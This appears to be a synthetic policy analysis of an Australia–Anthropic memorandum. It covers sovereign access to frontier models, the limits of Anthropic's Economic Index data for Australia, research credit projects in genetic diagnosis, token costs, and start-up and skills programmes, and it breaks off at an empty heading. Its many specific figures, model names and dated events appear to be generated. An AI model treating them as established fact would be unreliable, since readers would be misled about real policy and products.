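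The proposal rests first on the claim that Australia cannot build a frontier model of its own. Training one will cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why*, and countries including France, Japan and South Korea have invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models. A rich country could find a billion dollars once, but it is harder to find that much for every new generation of models, and to find the researchers. Critics reply that an Australian model need not be the best to be worth having. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* calls for a model that the country owns and runs, along with a reserved share of the computing power in foreign companies' Australian data centres. Local technology companies told a Senate committee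 in October that the government should buy from them even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements, according to *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026).

A second premise is that the best model matters for national security, for instance in finding malicious software or supporting troops, so a weaker Australian model would not be good enough. This is plausible for ASD, but the Department of Defence has different priorities. Chris Crozier, its chief AI and information officer, told the September hearing that Defence could not depend on technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". For a system that has to work during a war, a weaker model that cannot be turned off from overseas may be the better choice.

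The proposal also requires Australia to have some influence over the terms. The centre wants Australia to argue for priority access for trusted allies, or for tiers that give security agencies and vetted organisations the more powerful models. It also wants independent experts, with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, to check claims that a model's safeguards have failed. In return, Australia can offer critical minerals, data centre sites and specialised data, and can remind Washington that well-defended allies are useful to it. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* takes a similar view and proposes that Australia host model training so that the Americans need Australia as much as it needs them.

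The strongest objections are to the idea of bargaining for access. The Strategist's article of 15 June argues that Australia's assets are valuable but "do not compel reciprocity" from those who control the models, and that using the assets to bargain implies a threat to withhold something. Even a successful negotiation would leave Australia with a promise it could not enforce. The Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* argues more generally that AI companies answer to the laws of their home countries, and that no authority enforces the rules between states.

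Bradshaw proposes hosting models in Australia, because ASD's access is "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Local hosting would protect the agency if the connection failed. It would give less protection against a US government order, which Anthropic, as an American company, would presumably still have to obey.

Bargaining is still the only one of these options that could improve access to the best models soon, and Australia could also arrange a fallback for essential services. But a memorandum with Anthropic can cover only what Anthropic controls. If Anthropic had promised in April never to give American customers priority over Australian ones, that would not have kept Mythos 5 running on 12 June. In a separate arrangement, Anthropic could reasonably promise to warn Australian agencies as soon as it learns that it may have to withdraw a model, and to keep an older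 one available where the law allows.

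## Using Anthropic's Economic Index to track AI in the Australian economy

Anthropic's promise to share Economic Index data should be easier to keep than a promise of access to an unreleased model, because the company already collects the data and publishes much of it. Australian officials can learn a good deal from the Index about how people use Claude, but much less about AI in the economy as a whole. The Index alone cannot show whether AI has created or destroyed Australian jobs.

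### How Anthropic makes the Index

Anthropic (2026) published the newest edition, *Cadences*, on 26 June with a revised method. Most of the detail about Australia comes from the previous edition, so both methods matter.

For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from about one week in February. For the June edition, the company sampled conversations every day, which lets it track use by the hour and should make a school holiday or a product launch less likely to distort the results. It also looked at Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks.

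An Anthropic researcher then writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software groups the answers into categories, and the researcher sees only the categories and their percentages, not the conversations. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) reported results for a country, or for one task in one country, only if they were based on at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.

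This protects users but makes mistakes hard to find. In a post about sharing the data with outsiders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can catch the error by reading the conversations. The results also depend on which model does the classifying. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) ran the same conversations through two versions of Claude, and one classed 49% of them as automation while the other classed 45%. A change of a few points between editions may therefore come from the classifier.

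Anthropic then matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of what people do in different occupations. A request to repair a program goes under "modifying software to correct errors", which belongs to the computing occupations. The match describes the task and doesn't reliably show the person's occupation. If a farmer asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet formula, the Index may well record computing work. In June Anthropic added a label for the type of output Claude produced, with more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations in the chat service and Cowork, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

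Anthropic also records how people work with Claude, using five patterns:

- **Automation:** the user gives an instruction and takes the result ("directive"), or passes back corrections while Claude does the task ("feedback loop").
- **Augmentation:** the user asks for an explanation ("learning"), works on something together with Claude ("task iteration"), or has Claude check finished work ("validation").

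A separate autonomy score, from 1 to 5, measures how many decisions the user leaves to Claude. Translating a paragraph counts as automation but scores low for autonomy because Claude has little to decide.

Anthropic uses each conversation's IP address to assign it to a country and, in some countries, a state. It leaves out conversations that arrive through virtual private networks (VPNs) or hosting services. Many large employers and government agencies route their staff's traffic this way, so excluding these conversations probably removes more work use than home use.

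### The usage index and Australia's 4.11

The usage index adjusts for population:

**usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population**

Australia accounts for 1.6% of Claude.ai use, according to Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), a brief published for the signing of the MOU. That is about 3.9 times Australia's 0.41% share of the world's working-age population excluding China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Australia has roughly 17.5 million people of working age (15 to 64), compared with about 5.3 billion worldwide, or 4.3 billion without China. The population figures come mainly from the World Bank, according to the documentation reproduced in Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*.

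Treasury reported 4.11. The small gap comes from rounding and from not knowing which countries and conversations Anthropic counted. Dividing 1.6% by 4.11 implies that Australia had 0.39% of the working-age population used in the calculation.

An index of 4.11 means that Australians had about four times as many conversations with Claude, per person of working age, as the average for the countries covered. The share of Australians who used Claude may not be four times the average, because Anthropic counts conversations and a few heavy users can have many. The average also includes many poor countries where few people use Claude. Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% higher income per person tends to have about 0.7% more use per person, so Canada or the United States is a better comparison for Australia than the world average.

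The index cannot show growth either. If every country doubled its use of Claude, all the scores would stay the same.

Australia's rank has moved a lot in a year:

| Data | Usage index | Rank | Where the rank appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4.10 | 3rd | National AI Plan, December 2025 |
| November 2025 | 3.27 | 4th | Anthropic's announcement of its Sydney office, 10 March 2026 |
| February 2026 | 4.11 | 7th | Treasury's brief for Chalmers, 30 March 2026 |
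| June 2026 edition | More than 6 | 1st | Press reports, July 2026 |

Australia's two ranks from March 2026, fourth and seventh, are both correct because they come from different samples. When Anthropic reported fourth place on 10 March, its latest edition used the November sample, in which Australia scored 3.27, according to a study by the public relations firm 5WPR. A new edition with the February sample came out on 24 March. Six days later, Treasury officials used the newer data in a brief to the Treasurer that ranked Australia seventh out of 116 countries. They also attached Anthropic's older announcement, but the brief did not explain why the ranks differed.

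Australia's score rose between the two samples, but its rank fell because Luxembourg, Switzerland and Canada moved ahead of it. Luxembourg's position depends on very few people. It had only 333 conversations in the August 2025 sample, compared with 18,800 for Australia.

Trends in the index are harder to interpret than the ranks suggest. Australia's share of Claude use fell from 1.9% in August 2025 to 1.6% in February 2026, yet the index hardly changed. For both scores to be right, Australia's share of the working-age population would have had to fall from about 0.46% to 0.39% in six months, which did not happen. Anthropic must have changed either the set of countries or how it treats conversations it cannot locate. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported from the company's briefing for journalists that the index jumped to more than six in June. Because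 the jump coincided with the new sampling method, it would be unsafe to conclude that use per person in Australia had grown by half relative to the rest of the world.

### What Australians use Claude for

*How Australia Uses Claude* is based on the February sample of one million conversations, of which 1.6%, or about 16,000, were Australian. Anthropic classed 46% of these as work, 7% as coursework and 47% as personal, a split close to that in other rich English-speaking countries.

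Treasury told Chalmers that the most common tasks were drafting emails, working on academic assignments and fixing IT problems. General coding help made up 13.5% of Australian conversations, compared with 16.8% worldwide. Australians asked more often than average for help with managing their personal lives (1.9 percentage points above the global share), health and wellbeing (1.8), workplace correspondence (1.7), business documents (1.6) and financial guidance (1.3).

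Australians may use AI for study more than the February figures suggest. Future Campus' *AI Assisted Homework Helps Australia To Global Lead in AI Usage* (2026), citing the June edition, reports that homework was the largest use in Australia, at 9.3%, ahead of business operations at 5.7%. "Homework" and "coursework" may not be the same category. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because most Australian universities had not started teaching when Anthropic took its sample in early February.

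When the 100 most common tasks in Australia were grouped by occupation, computing's share was 8 percentage points lower than in the global top 100, and education's was 2.7 points lower. The share for management was 2.3 points higher, and the shares for office work and the sciences were each 1.3 points higher. These figures describe tasks and don't show the occupations of the people using Claude. In a survey Anthropic ran alongside the June edition, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

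In its announcement of the MOU, Anthropic described Australian use as "the most diverse among English-speaking nations". The evidence for this is weak. Anthropic measured diversity by the share of a country's use that went to its 100 most common tasks, so a lower share means more variety. Australia scored 47.3%, the United States 47.7%, the United Kingdom 48.3% and Canada 50.2%. New Zealand and Ireland had too little data to include. Australia's sample was 16,000 conversations, so chance alone could move its figure by about 0.8 points in either direction, and its lead over the United States may not be real. Its 5-point difference from the global figure of 52.3% is well outside that margin.

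Australians also delegate a little less than average. Tarre puts augmentation in the June edition at 54.5% for Australia, against 51.4% globally. In February, the tasks Australians brought to Claude would have taken a skilled person an estimated 2.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.3 hours for the average country. Australian workers seem to stay involved in what Claude does, which might reassure ministers, but the February figures exclude business use through the API. In its January edition, Anthropic classed about three-quarters of API interactions worldwide as automation.

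Differences within Australia are large. The index in this table compares each state with the national average, which is 1. The last column multiplies each state's share by the total of about 16,000.

| State or territory | Share of Australian use | Usage index | Approximate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 37.2% | 1.20 | 6,000 |
| Victoria | 30.8% | 1.19 | 4,900 |
| Queensland | 17.7% | Below 1 | 2,800 |
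| Western Australia | 7.6% | 0.68 | 1,200 |
| South Australia | 4.6% | Below 1 | 700 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1.4% | Below 1 | 220 |
| Tasmania | 0.6% | 0.32 | 100 |
| Northern Territory | 0.1% | 0.12 | 16 |

The Northern Territory's score depends on around 16 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for that count runs from 9 to 26, so the true index could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.2. Use there is clearly low, but the score could double in a later edition by chance alone.

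People in richer countries use Claude more, but this pattern does not hold across Australian states, where Anthropic thinks the mix of jobs matters more. Western Australia has the highest output per person and a lot of mining, but low Claude use. New South Wales and Victoria have more people in finance, professional services and technology. To explain Canberra's usage, Anthropic suggests that public servants may face barriers to using Claude. These explanations are plausible, though eight states and territories are too few to test them properly. The federal government could check the explanation for Canberra, since it knows which AI tools its agencies allow.

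### The four sectors in the MOU

Clause 3.1 focuses particularly on natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services, and Anthropic said it would start with them. The Index is poorly suited to this because it sorts AI use by occupational task, not industry. It doesn't distinguish an accountant at a mine from an accountant at a hospital. An official would have to track the tasks most closely tied to each sector and would miss the rest of that sector's use.

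Many of those tasks will be missing as well. A task appears only if it has at least 15 conversations, or about 0.09% of Australian use. Only 171 distinct tasks appeared in the Australian data in February, compared with 3,258 worldwide.

For natural resources, the data could show whether geologists, mining engineers and environmental scientists use Claude to write reports and analyse measurements. Western Australia's low score may mean that the industry's workers do not use it much, but the state had only about 1,200 conversations, of which perhaps 550 were for work. If one in twenty of the work conversations concerned geology or mining engineering, that would be fewer than 30, spread over many tasks, and most of those tasks would fall below the minimum. The Index would also miss the AI that matters most at many mine sites, such as driverless trucks and systems that predict equipment failures.

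The problem is worse in agriculture, because it employs fewer people and much of the work is physical. The labels for what Claude produces might help a little, for example by separating a grant application from advice about a crop disease. But on a family farm, it would often be hard for Claude to classify a question as work or personal. If farmers use a company's app built on Claude, their questions reach Anthropic through the API, and the public country data does not include them.

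Health is easier to track, at least from the patient's side. Requests for support with health and wellbeing are unusually common in Australia. A health department could learn from them what people ask a chatbot before, or instead of, seeing a doctor, but not whether the answers were right or whether anyone acted on them. Use by doctors and nurses is harder to track because a hospital that wants AI to write up consultations will probably buy a product that works with its records system. Whether that product runs on Claude through the API or on a competitor's model, its use would not appear in the Australian figures.

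The largest gap in the data is probably in financial services, even though Anthropic's customers there include the Commonwealth Bank. *How Australia Uses Claude* shows many requests for financial guidance, but these could come from households as easily as from banks. In the March edition, Anthropic found that automated trading and market monitoring had at least doubled as a share of API use in three months. An Australian regulator could not tell from the published data how much of this was happening in Sydney.

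### What the Index leaves out

The Index measures use of Claude, not of AI in general. If a thousand Australian firms switched from ChatGPT to Claude, the Index would show a rise even if their total AI use stayed the same, and it would show a fall if they later switched to Microsoft's Copilot. A ranking of countries by Claude use, like the one in the National AI Plan, is therefore weak evidence that a country leads in AI.

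Business use is the other big gap. The public country data for February covers Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans, which mostly serve individuals, and excludes staff who use Claude through a company account. When Anthropic first published location data in 2025, its API data had no country breakdown, and the January edition broke down only Claude.ai use by country. The global API figures cover only traffic that goes directly to Anthropic, so they exclude customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon.

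This gap can make a trend look like its opposite. Between August 2025 and February 2026, computing tasks fell by 18% as a share of Claude.ai use and rose by 14% as a share of API use, as programmers moved to tools that use the API. Australia's low share of coding might therefore mean that Australians do less programming with Claude or that their programmers switched earlier, and the country data can't show which.

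A conversation with Claude also doesn't necessarily raise output. In the January edition, Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API interactions, but Anthropic had checked this method against human ratings on only a small set of transcripts. The company estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade, then cut this to about 1 point after allowing for tasks that fail. The Index doesn't record whether workers use the time they save to produce more, go home earlier or correct Claude's mistakes.

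### Checking it against Australian statistics

The data is more useful when compared with official figures. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) publishes employment by detailed occupation every quarter, along with job vacancies and output by industry. Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's workforce adviser, counts online job advertisements by occupation. Anthropic used ABS figures for state population and output in its brief on Australia, but it did not compare Claude use with Australian employment.

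A basic check on jobs would go roughly as follows.

1. Translate O*NET's American occupations into Australia's own classification, and record where the match is poor.
2. Choose the occupations where Claude does a large share of the tasks in an automated way. Do this before looking at the employment figures, so that nobody can pick occupations to fit a story.
3. Pair each with a similar occupation, in pay and industry, where people use Claude little.
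4. Compare employment, hours and vacancies in the two groups, starting several years before AI tools became common.
5. Look at young workers separately, because employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

Customer service would be a sensible place to start. Anthropic wrote in its March edition that Claude handles a high share of these workers' tasks through automated API systems, so their jobs may be more likely to change. If Australian employment in customer service fell by 5% in a year while employment in the paired occupation stayed level, AI could be the reason, but so could two banks moving their call centres to Manila. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to know which employers had adopted AI and when.

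Australia is fairly well placed to do this. Employers report each pay run to the tax office, and the ABS uses the records to track jobs and wages. Researchers could link these records to occupations from tax returns or the census. Anthropic notes that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have already used its split between automation and augmentation to study shifts in the labour market. Their study used global patterns of Claude use, and an Australian one could do the same without waiting for better local data.

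ABS business surveys can provide the other check, on adoption, because unlike the Index they can cover firms that use any AI system or none. If the surveys showed AI spreading quickly in mining while Claude use in Western Australia stayed low, mining companies would probably be using other products or reaching Claude through company systems.

Anthropic's April 2026 survey covers the job expectations of about 9,700 Claude users who had enough recent activity to be included. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. More than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and prospects.

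These answers are weak evidence about Australia because Anthropic did not report Australian results separately and the sample is far from typical of any workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Someone who has already lost a job to AI may also have less reason to use Claude every week. The survey is most useful as a source of questions for an Australian survey with a representative sample, including people who do not use AI.

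None of this evidence establishes that AI has raised or lowered employment in Australia. The Index can suggest where an effect would appear first, but confirming one requires employment records.

### Whether Australia gets more than the public

Anyone can download the data behind the Index. The collection that includes Handa, Tamkin and colleagues' *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) has files listing conversations by country, task and pattern of use, under a licence that allows reuse. The files contain much less data for small places. The February file has 4,704 conversations for the United Arab Emirates, which is enough to list individual tasks, some of which have exactly 15 conversations. For Andorra, it has 74 conversations and lists no tasks.

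There is no public sign that Anthropic had given the Australian government anything beyond this by early December 2026. The figures in Treasury's March brief match the published ones, and officials wrote the brief before the signing. *How Australia Uses Claude* is helpful, but Anthropic released it publicly on the day of the signing, and it has no breakdown by the four sectors. Anthropic has also published a similar brief on India, so it is not a special benefit of the MOU. No joint study of the four sectors appears to have been published. An archived copy of Anthropic's public dashboard from mid-November still gave 26 June as the date of its last update.

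The two sides may have exchanged data privately. The easiest way to find out would be to ask the industry department and Treasury for the date of each transfer and a list of the variables in it. If officials use only the public files, that would satisfy clause 3.1 but probably not Anthropic's separate promise to share data.

In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic went further and let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use: laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only grouped results, and a team at Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic could review the findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that would help people break its rules, but had no other control over them. It removed or altered less than 5%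 of the categories in each study and told the researchers why.

An Australian agreement could borrow most of these terms:

| Subject | What the agreement should specify |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Company accounts and direct API use by customers based in Australia, as well as consumer plans |
| Sample | About 250,000 Australian conversations for each study |
| Industry | Business customers grouped by Australian industry, with a minimum number of firms in each group |
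| Comparability | The classifier used, and a re-run of one older sample whenever the method changes |
| Uncertainty | The number of conversations behind every percentage |
| Questions | A right for officials and independent researchers to propose their own |
| Publication | Review by Anthropic on the same limited grounds as in the pilot |
| Timing | Fixed delivery dates and a named contact on each side |

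The larger sample would make the most immediate difference. With 250,000 Australian conversations and the same minimum of 15, a task would need to make up only 0.006% of use to appear, about one-sixteenth of the present level. Geology and crop science tasks might then be included. Grouping customers by industry would help even more with finance and health, but it is more delicate to request. A bank may not want the government to know how much of its work it gives to Claude, especially if its regulator could see the answer. The ABS would be better placed to hold such data than a department with a policy to defend, because the law already restricts how the ABS can release information that might identify a business.

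The main practical objection is the time and resources required. Anthropic described the pilot as slow and resource intensive, and had not decided how far to expand it. The researchers also had trouble writing good questions. Some that worked in tests on a public collection of chatbot conversations gave misleading categories on real Claude data. A government team new to the tool would probably make the same mistakes. It would be reasonable to begin with one sector and a short list of questions that the ABS and Anthropic had tested together. Financial services is a good candidate, since Claude already has large customers there and the public data misses much of what they do.

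## Claude credits, skills and public services

The AUD 3 million that Anthropic announced alongside the MOU consists of API credits, which recipients can spend only on Claude. The credits come from AI for Science, an Anthropic programme for researchers at universities and non-profit institutions. The credits are easier to track than most of the MOU because each recipient has a specific project, and some of the people doing the work have described it publicly. Anthropic's plans for workers' training and the public service are much vaguer.

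### Six projects at four institutions

Anthropic announced the total without a breakdown. The institutions' shares may well be unequal, since the Australian National University (ANU) received AUD 500,000 for computing courses alone and also has a medical project. An equal split would give each institution AUD 750,000.

ANU's medical team, led by Dan Andrews, is analysing genetic sequences to help diagnose rare diseases. A diagnosis can currently depend on whether a specialist is available. The team is building software that applies the specialists' knowledge the same way every time. Andrews said Claude Code had sped up the work so much that the team was planning to take on larger problems. If the finished software can run without Claude, ANU could keep using it after the credits run out.

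Joseph Powell's group at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney is working with the University of New South Wales to study how genetic differences cause disease in specific types of cell. The group has hundreds of terabytes of data on individual cells from tens of thousands of people. In *How the Garvan Institute is changing the way it does science*, an interview that Anthropic published as a customer story, Powell said the group had found how about 40% of genetic risk factors for disease act in individual cells. He said the main papers were still to come, so outsiders could not yet check the figure. Powell did not credit Claude with the finding. When asked about Claude's role, he described the later work of planning experiments and designing treatments.

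Murdoch Children's Research Institute (MCRI) in Melbourne will use Claude in its stem cell programme to identify drug targets for childhood heart disease. MCRI says that donor hearts are scarce and that children who receive one must take immune-suppressing drugs for life. Claude could help researchers choose which targets to try first, but they would still have to test each one in the laboratory.

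MCRI and Garvan also jointly run the Centre for Population Genomics, which is automating the genetic diagnosis of children.

The Curtin Institute for Data Science in Perth has the broadest project, which will use Claude to support academics in fields from law and the humanities to engineering. Such a service is hard to judge because it has no single result. The University of Toronto has a similar gift, and the Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits* describes a competition for researchers who want a share. Curtin could make its work easier to follow by publishing a list of the projects it supports.

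ANU's School of Computing is spending its credits on teaching. Student teams were already using Claude in the first half of 2026. For the second half, ANU planned to use the credits in a large first-year course, a fourth-year course and a new one called Agentic Coding Studio, in which students direct AI agents to build web applications. Ben Swift, who runs the new course, had to share the credits among about 200 students. *The road to COMP4020* (Swift, 2026) describes a program that sits between the students and Claude, gives each student a quota, logs all traffic and limits the damage if someone leaks an access key.

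### How Claude could help diagnose a child

Daniel MacArthur, who leads the genetic diagnosis project, told Anthropic that rare genetic conditions together affect about one in 17 Australians, and that more than half of affected families cannot get a clear answer about the cause. A laboratory can now easily read all three billion letters of a child's DNA. Finding the cause is harder because every person has millions of variants (places where their DNA differs from other people's), and usually only one or two cause the disease.

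Software can discard most of these variants. For each one that remains, an expert has to search databases, clinical registries and published papers, which can take many hours. If the expert finds nothing, the family may wait years for someone to look again. Researchers link new genes to diseases every week, so the answer may be published long before then.

MacArthur's team wants Claude to take over much of the searching. One agent would check how common a variant is in the population, another would search clinical registries, and a third would follow new papers. The agents would run continuously and alert a human curator to anything relevant to a particular child. The curator would decide what the evidence means.

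A language model can misread a paper or cite one that does not exist, so the curator should open the source and confirm that it concerns the same variant. The curator also has to check that the variant is really present in the child's data, that the parents' DNA fits the way the disease is inherited, and that the child's symptoms match. The curator should take particular care in judging rarity, because a common and harmless variant can look rare in a database that includes few people of the child's ancestry. An accredited laboratory should confirm the finding before anyone tells the family. Victorian Clinical Genetics Services (VCGS), which is working with MacArthur's team, already has a suitable last step for its existing software. VCGS promises in *Automated reanalysis using Talos* to discuss new findings with the doctors who ordered the test before it issues an amended report.

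That existing software, Talos, is the right yardstick for the Claude project. The Centre for Population Genomics built it with Microsoft and other partners, and it rechecks stored DNA data against public databases as they change. Microsoft's *Talos* gives the results:

| Measure | Talos |
|---|---|
| Known diagnoses recovered, where both parents' DNA was available | 90% |
| Candidate variants for an expert to review | 1.3 per family |
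| New diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people | 241 (5.1%) |
| Average time from public evidence to diagnosis | 32 days |
| Candidates on later monthly runs | One per 200 patients |

MacArthur's description of families waiting years therefore applies less to patients whose laboratory uses Talos. Every month, VCGS rechecks eligible undiagnosed cases from 2019 onwards, free of charge. Claude would be worth adding only if it found diagnoses that Talos misses or saved experts time on the candidates Talos finds.

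Many of the diagnoses that Talos missed involved variants that the main public database did not yet support. Human analysts had relied on other evidence for these, such as laboratory experiments. A model that can read papers has a reasonable chance of finding that evidence, but also of flooding the curators with weak leads, which Talos's designers deliberately avoided.

A fair test would run Talos alone and Talos with Claude on the same undiagnosed patients. The team could then compare confirmed diagnoses, candidates per family and hours of expert work per diagnosis. Solved cases would be less useful because Claude may have learned the answers from published reports during training.

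### What the credits buy

Anthropic bills by the token, a piece of text of about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. It charges more for output (what Claude writes) than for input (what Claude reads). When Anthropic announced the start-up credits, it equated USD 50,000 with about AUD 72,000. At that rate an equal share of the research credits comes to:

**AUD 750,000 × 50,000 ÷ 72,000 ≈ USD 521,000**

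Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the price of the company's strongest generally available model for technical work as USD 8 per million input tokens and USD 40 per million output tokens. If a project uses four input tokens for each output token, the average price is USD 14.40 per million, and the share buys about 36 billion tokens, or 27 billion words. It buys more tokens on cheaper models. The prices of the other two models here come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October.

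| Model | Input / output price per million tokens (USD) | Tokens for an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 | 36 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | 72 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 / 10 | 145 billion |

The four-to-one ratio is an assumption. An agent that reads long papers and writes short notes would have a much higher ratio of input to output, which would lower the average price. Anthropic also charges half price for large batches of requests that can wait.

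*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 9 November that the new models cost 20% less than their predecessors, so each dollar of credit an institution had not yet spent bought 25% more tokens of the top model. The AUD 3 million is a list price, and providing the credits presumably costs Anthropic less.

For the diagnosis project, an equal share would cover about 24,000 variants at USD 22 each, if Claude read 20 papers about each variant and wrote 50,000 tokens of notes. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper in PDF form takes 125,000 tokens, so the reading would come to 2.5 million tokens and cost USD 20. The notes would cost another USD 2.

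The share is more than enough if Claude researches only the variants Talos has already selected. With 10,000 patients, each later monthly run of Talos would produce about 50 candidates, which Claude could research for USD 1,100. But searching for variants Talos misses, by having Claude read about 50 variants for each of 5,000 patients, would cost USD 5.5 million, more than ten times the share. For that search, the team would need a cheap way to decide which variants deserve a closer look.

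### What credits cannot buy

Credits do not pay for DNA sequencing, laboratory experiments, secure storage or the salaries of curators and software engineers. ANU gave students in the computing course a separate allowance for a hosting service because they had to put their applications online.

In genetic diagnosis, the availability of clinicians and patients may well limit results more than computing does. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* describes a pilot at Boston Children's Hospital in which software found candidate variants in 42 patients. Further review found 33 of them highly likely to explain the disease. The hospital still had trouble because clinicians had left and patients were hard to reach, problems that more tokens would not have solved.

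Public funding for this work in Australia is narrow. According to *Reanalysis of genomic data, how do we do it now*, a study of Australian practice, the federal government began paying in 2020 for two rounds of reanalysis for patients under 15, at least 18 months after the first test. A system that looks for answers every day would need funding for follow-up and a rule on who is responsible when new evidence appears about a child whose doctor has moved on.

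### Patient data, reliance and independence

A person's genome can identify them even without a name, and it reveals things about their relatives. The agents don't have to send Claude the whole genome, because a search for papers about a variant requires only the variant and a short description of the symptoms. For a disease with a handful of known patients, though, even that may identify a family. The Garvan researchers did not tell Anthropic's interviewer what patient data they send, but their ethics committees should have a written record of it.

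Anthropic's default data settings may not suit a hospital. The company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. At the standard price, Anthropic can process requests anywhere, and for 10% more a customer can restrict processing to the United States. An institution that wanted its data to stay in Australia might have to use Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, where Anthropic's credits may not apply.

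Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons could also interfere with diagnostic work. When they flag a question to Fable 5.2 about biology, an older model may answer instead. Anthropic has reduced the number of false alarms since it released Fable 5, and life sciences researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. A diagnostic team should still record which model answered each question, or it will not know why two similar cases got different results.

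Relying on one supplier is riskier for a clinical service than for a research project. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June when the US government restricted foreign access, and a diagnostic system has to be tested again whenever its model changes. The Centre for Population Genomics is well placed because Talos is open source and does not need Claude. ANU is not tied to Anthropic either. Google has supported AI research and education in the same computing school, and Joan Leach, a deputy vice-chancellor, said the university would "continue to work with a range of partners".

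Swift, from the computing course, gave the clearest reply on independence when he called the credits "a no-strings-attached gift, for us to use as we see fit". He also described Claude Code as his daily tool and its models as the leaders in the field, so he is not a neutral judge of the product. But nothing in his account suggests that Anthropic controls what he teaches or publishes.

The medical projects need more care because MacArthur's team is building its system with Anthropic. The company has an interest in a good result, so people outside the project should run the comparison with Talos. Anthropic is also moving into drug research. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reported in July that the company had started an internal drug discovery programme, and Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) added in September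 that it had its own laboratory and wanted to find treatments for rare diseases. Garvan and MCRI are also looking for drug targets, so their agreements with Anthropic should prevent its drug researchers from seeing what the institutes ask Claude. The agreements should also leave the institutes free to publish bad results, and papers from the projects should disclose the credits.

### Results by early December 2026

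| Project | Public evidence so far | What would show a result |
|---|---|---|
| ANU, rare diseases | The team was building software in April | Released software, with diagnoses that laboratories have confirmed |
| ANU, computing courses | A full course from July to October | Student results and the amount spent |
| Garvan, specific cell types | Powell's account of the research | Published papers that explain Claude's part |
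| Garvan and MCRI, genetic diagnosis | MacArthur's account of the planned system | A comparison with Talos |
| MCRI, childhood heart disease | Anthropic's announcement | A target that holds up in the laboratory |
| Curtin, data science support | Anthropic's announcement | A list of projects and what came of them |

The best evidence of delivery comes from ANU. The class page for its Agentic Coding Studio lists dates from 27 July to 30 October, a requirement to use Claude Code and a promised credit allocation for each student. Over ten weekly sessions, students earned half their marks for a working prototype and half for joining the discussion and explaining how the agent had produced their work. This assessment was sensible, because a student who had simply accepted whatever Claude wrote would have struggled with the second half.

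Garvan reports that more than 20 of its software engineers and data scientists use AI agents for programming, but none of the medical teams appears to have publicly credited Claude with a confirmed diagnosis or a new drug target. Neither MCRI nor Curtin seems to have published its own account of the credits. Eight months is a short time in medical research, so the lack of results is not yet a sign of failure. The diagnosis project, at least, should have figures to compare with those for Talos by the end of 2027.

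### Start-ups, workers and small businesses

On 30 March Anthropic announced a separate credit programme for start-ups in drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and medical diagnostics. Each can receive up to USD 50,000, which buys about 3.5 billion tokens of Fable 5.2 on the same assumptions as before. Only venture-backed companies are eligible, which excludes university spin-outs that have not yet raised money. Anthropic's announcement of the MOU gives no total budget or number of places. Ten companies at the maximum would receive about as much as one institution would if the research credits were split equally.

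The programme fits clause 5.1, on powering start-ups, but it is also a way for Anthropic to win customers. A company that builds its product on free Claude credits will probably pay for Claude when the credits run out, which is a fair exchange if the product works. Judging the programme would require knowing how many companies joined, what they built, and how many were still operating a year after their credits ended.

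Anthropic did not announce a course, a provider or a number of training places for workers. The ANU courses should not count towards its promise in clause 5.2 to support workers' skills, because most of their students are not yet in the workforce.

The two bodies that clause 5.1 suggests as partners could reach different people. The National AI Centre could help small businesses that have no technical staff. The Future Skills Organisation, which covers finance, technology and business, could put AI skills into qualifications that employers already recognise. Either would have to make sure the training was useful to people whose employers use a different product, for example by teaching them how to check an AI-written invoice or contract rather than how to find their way around Claude's menus.

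Enrolments are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. For a small business, a better measure is whether the owner still uses AI for a real task three months later, and whether it saves time after including the time spent checking the work.

### Claude in the Australian Public Service

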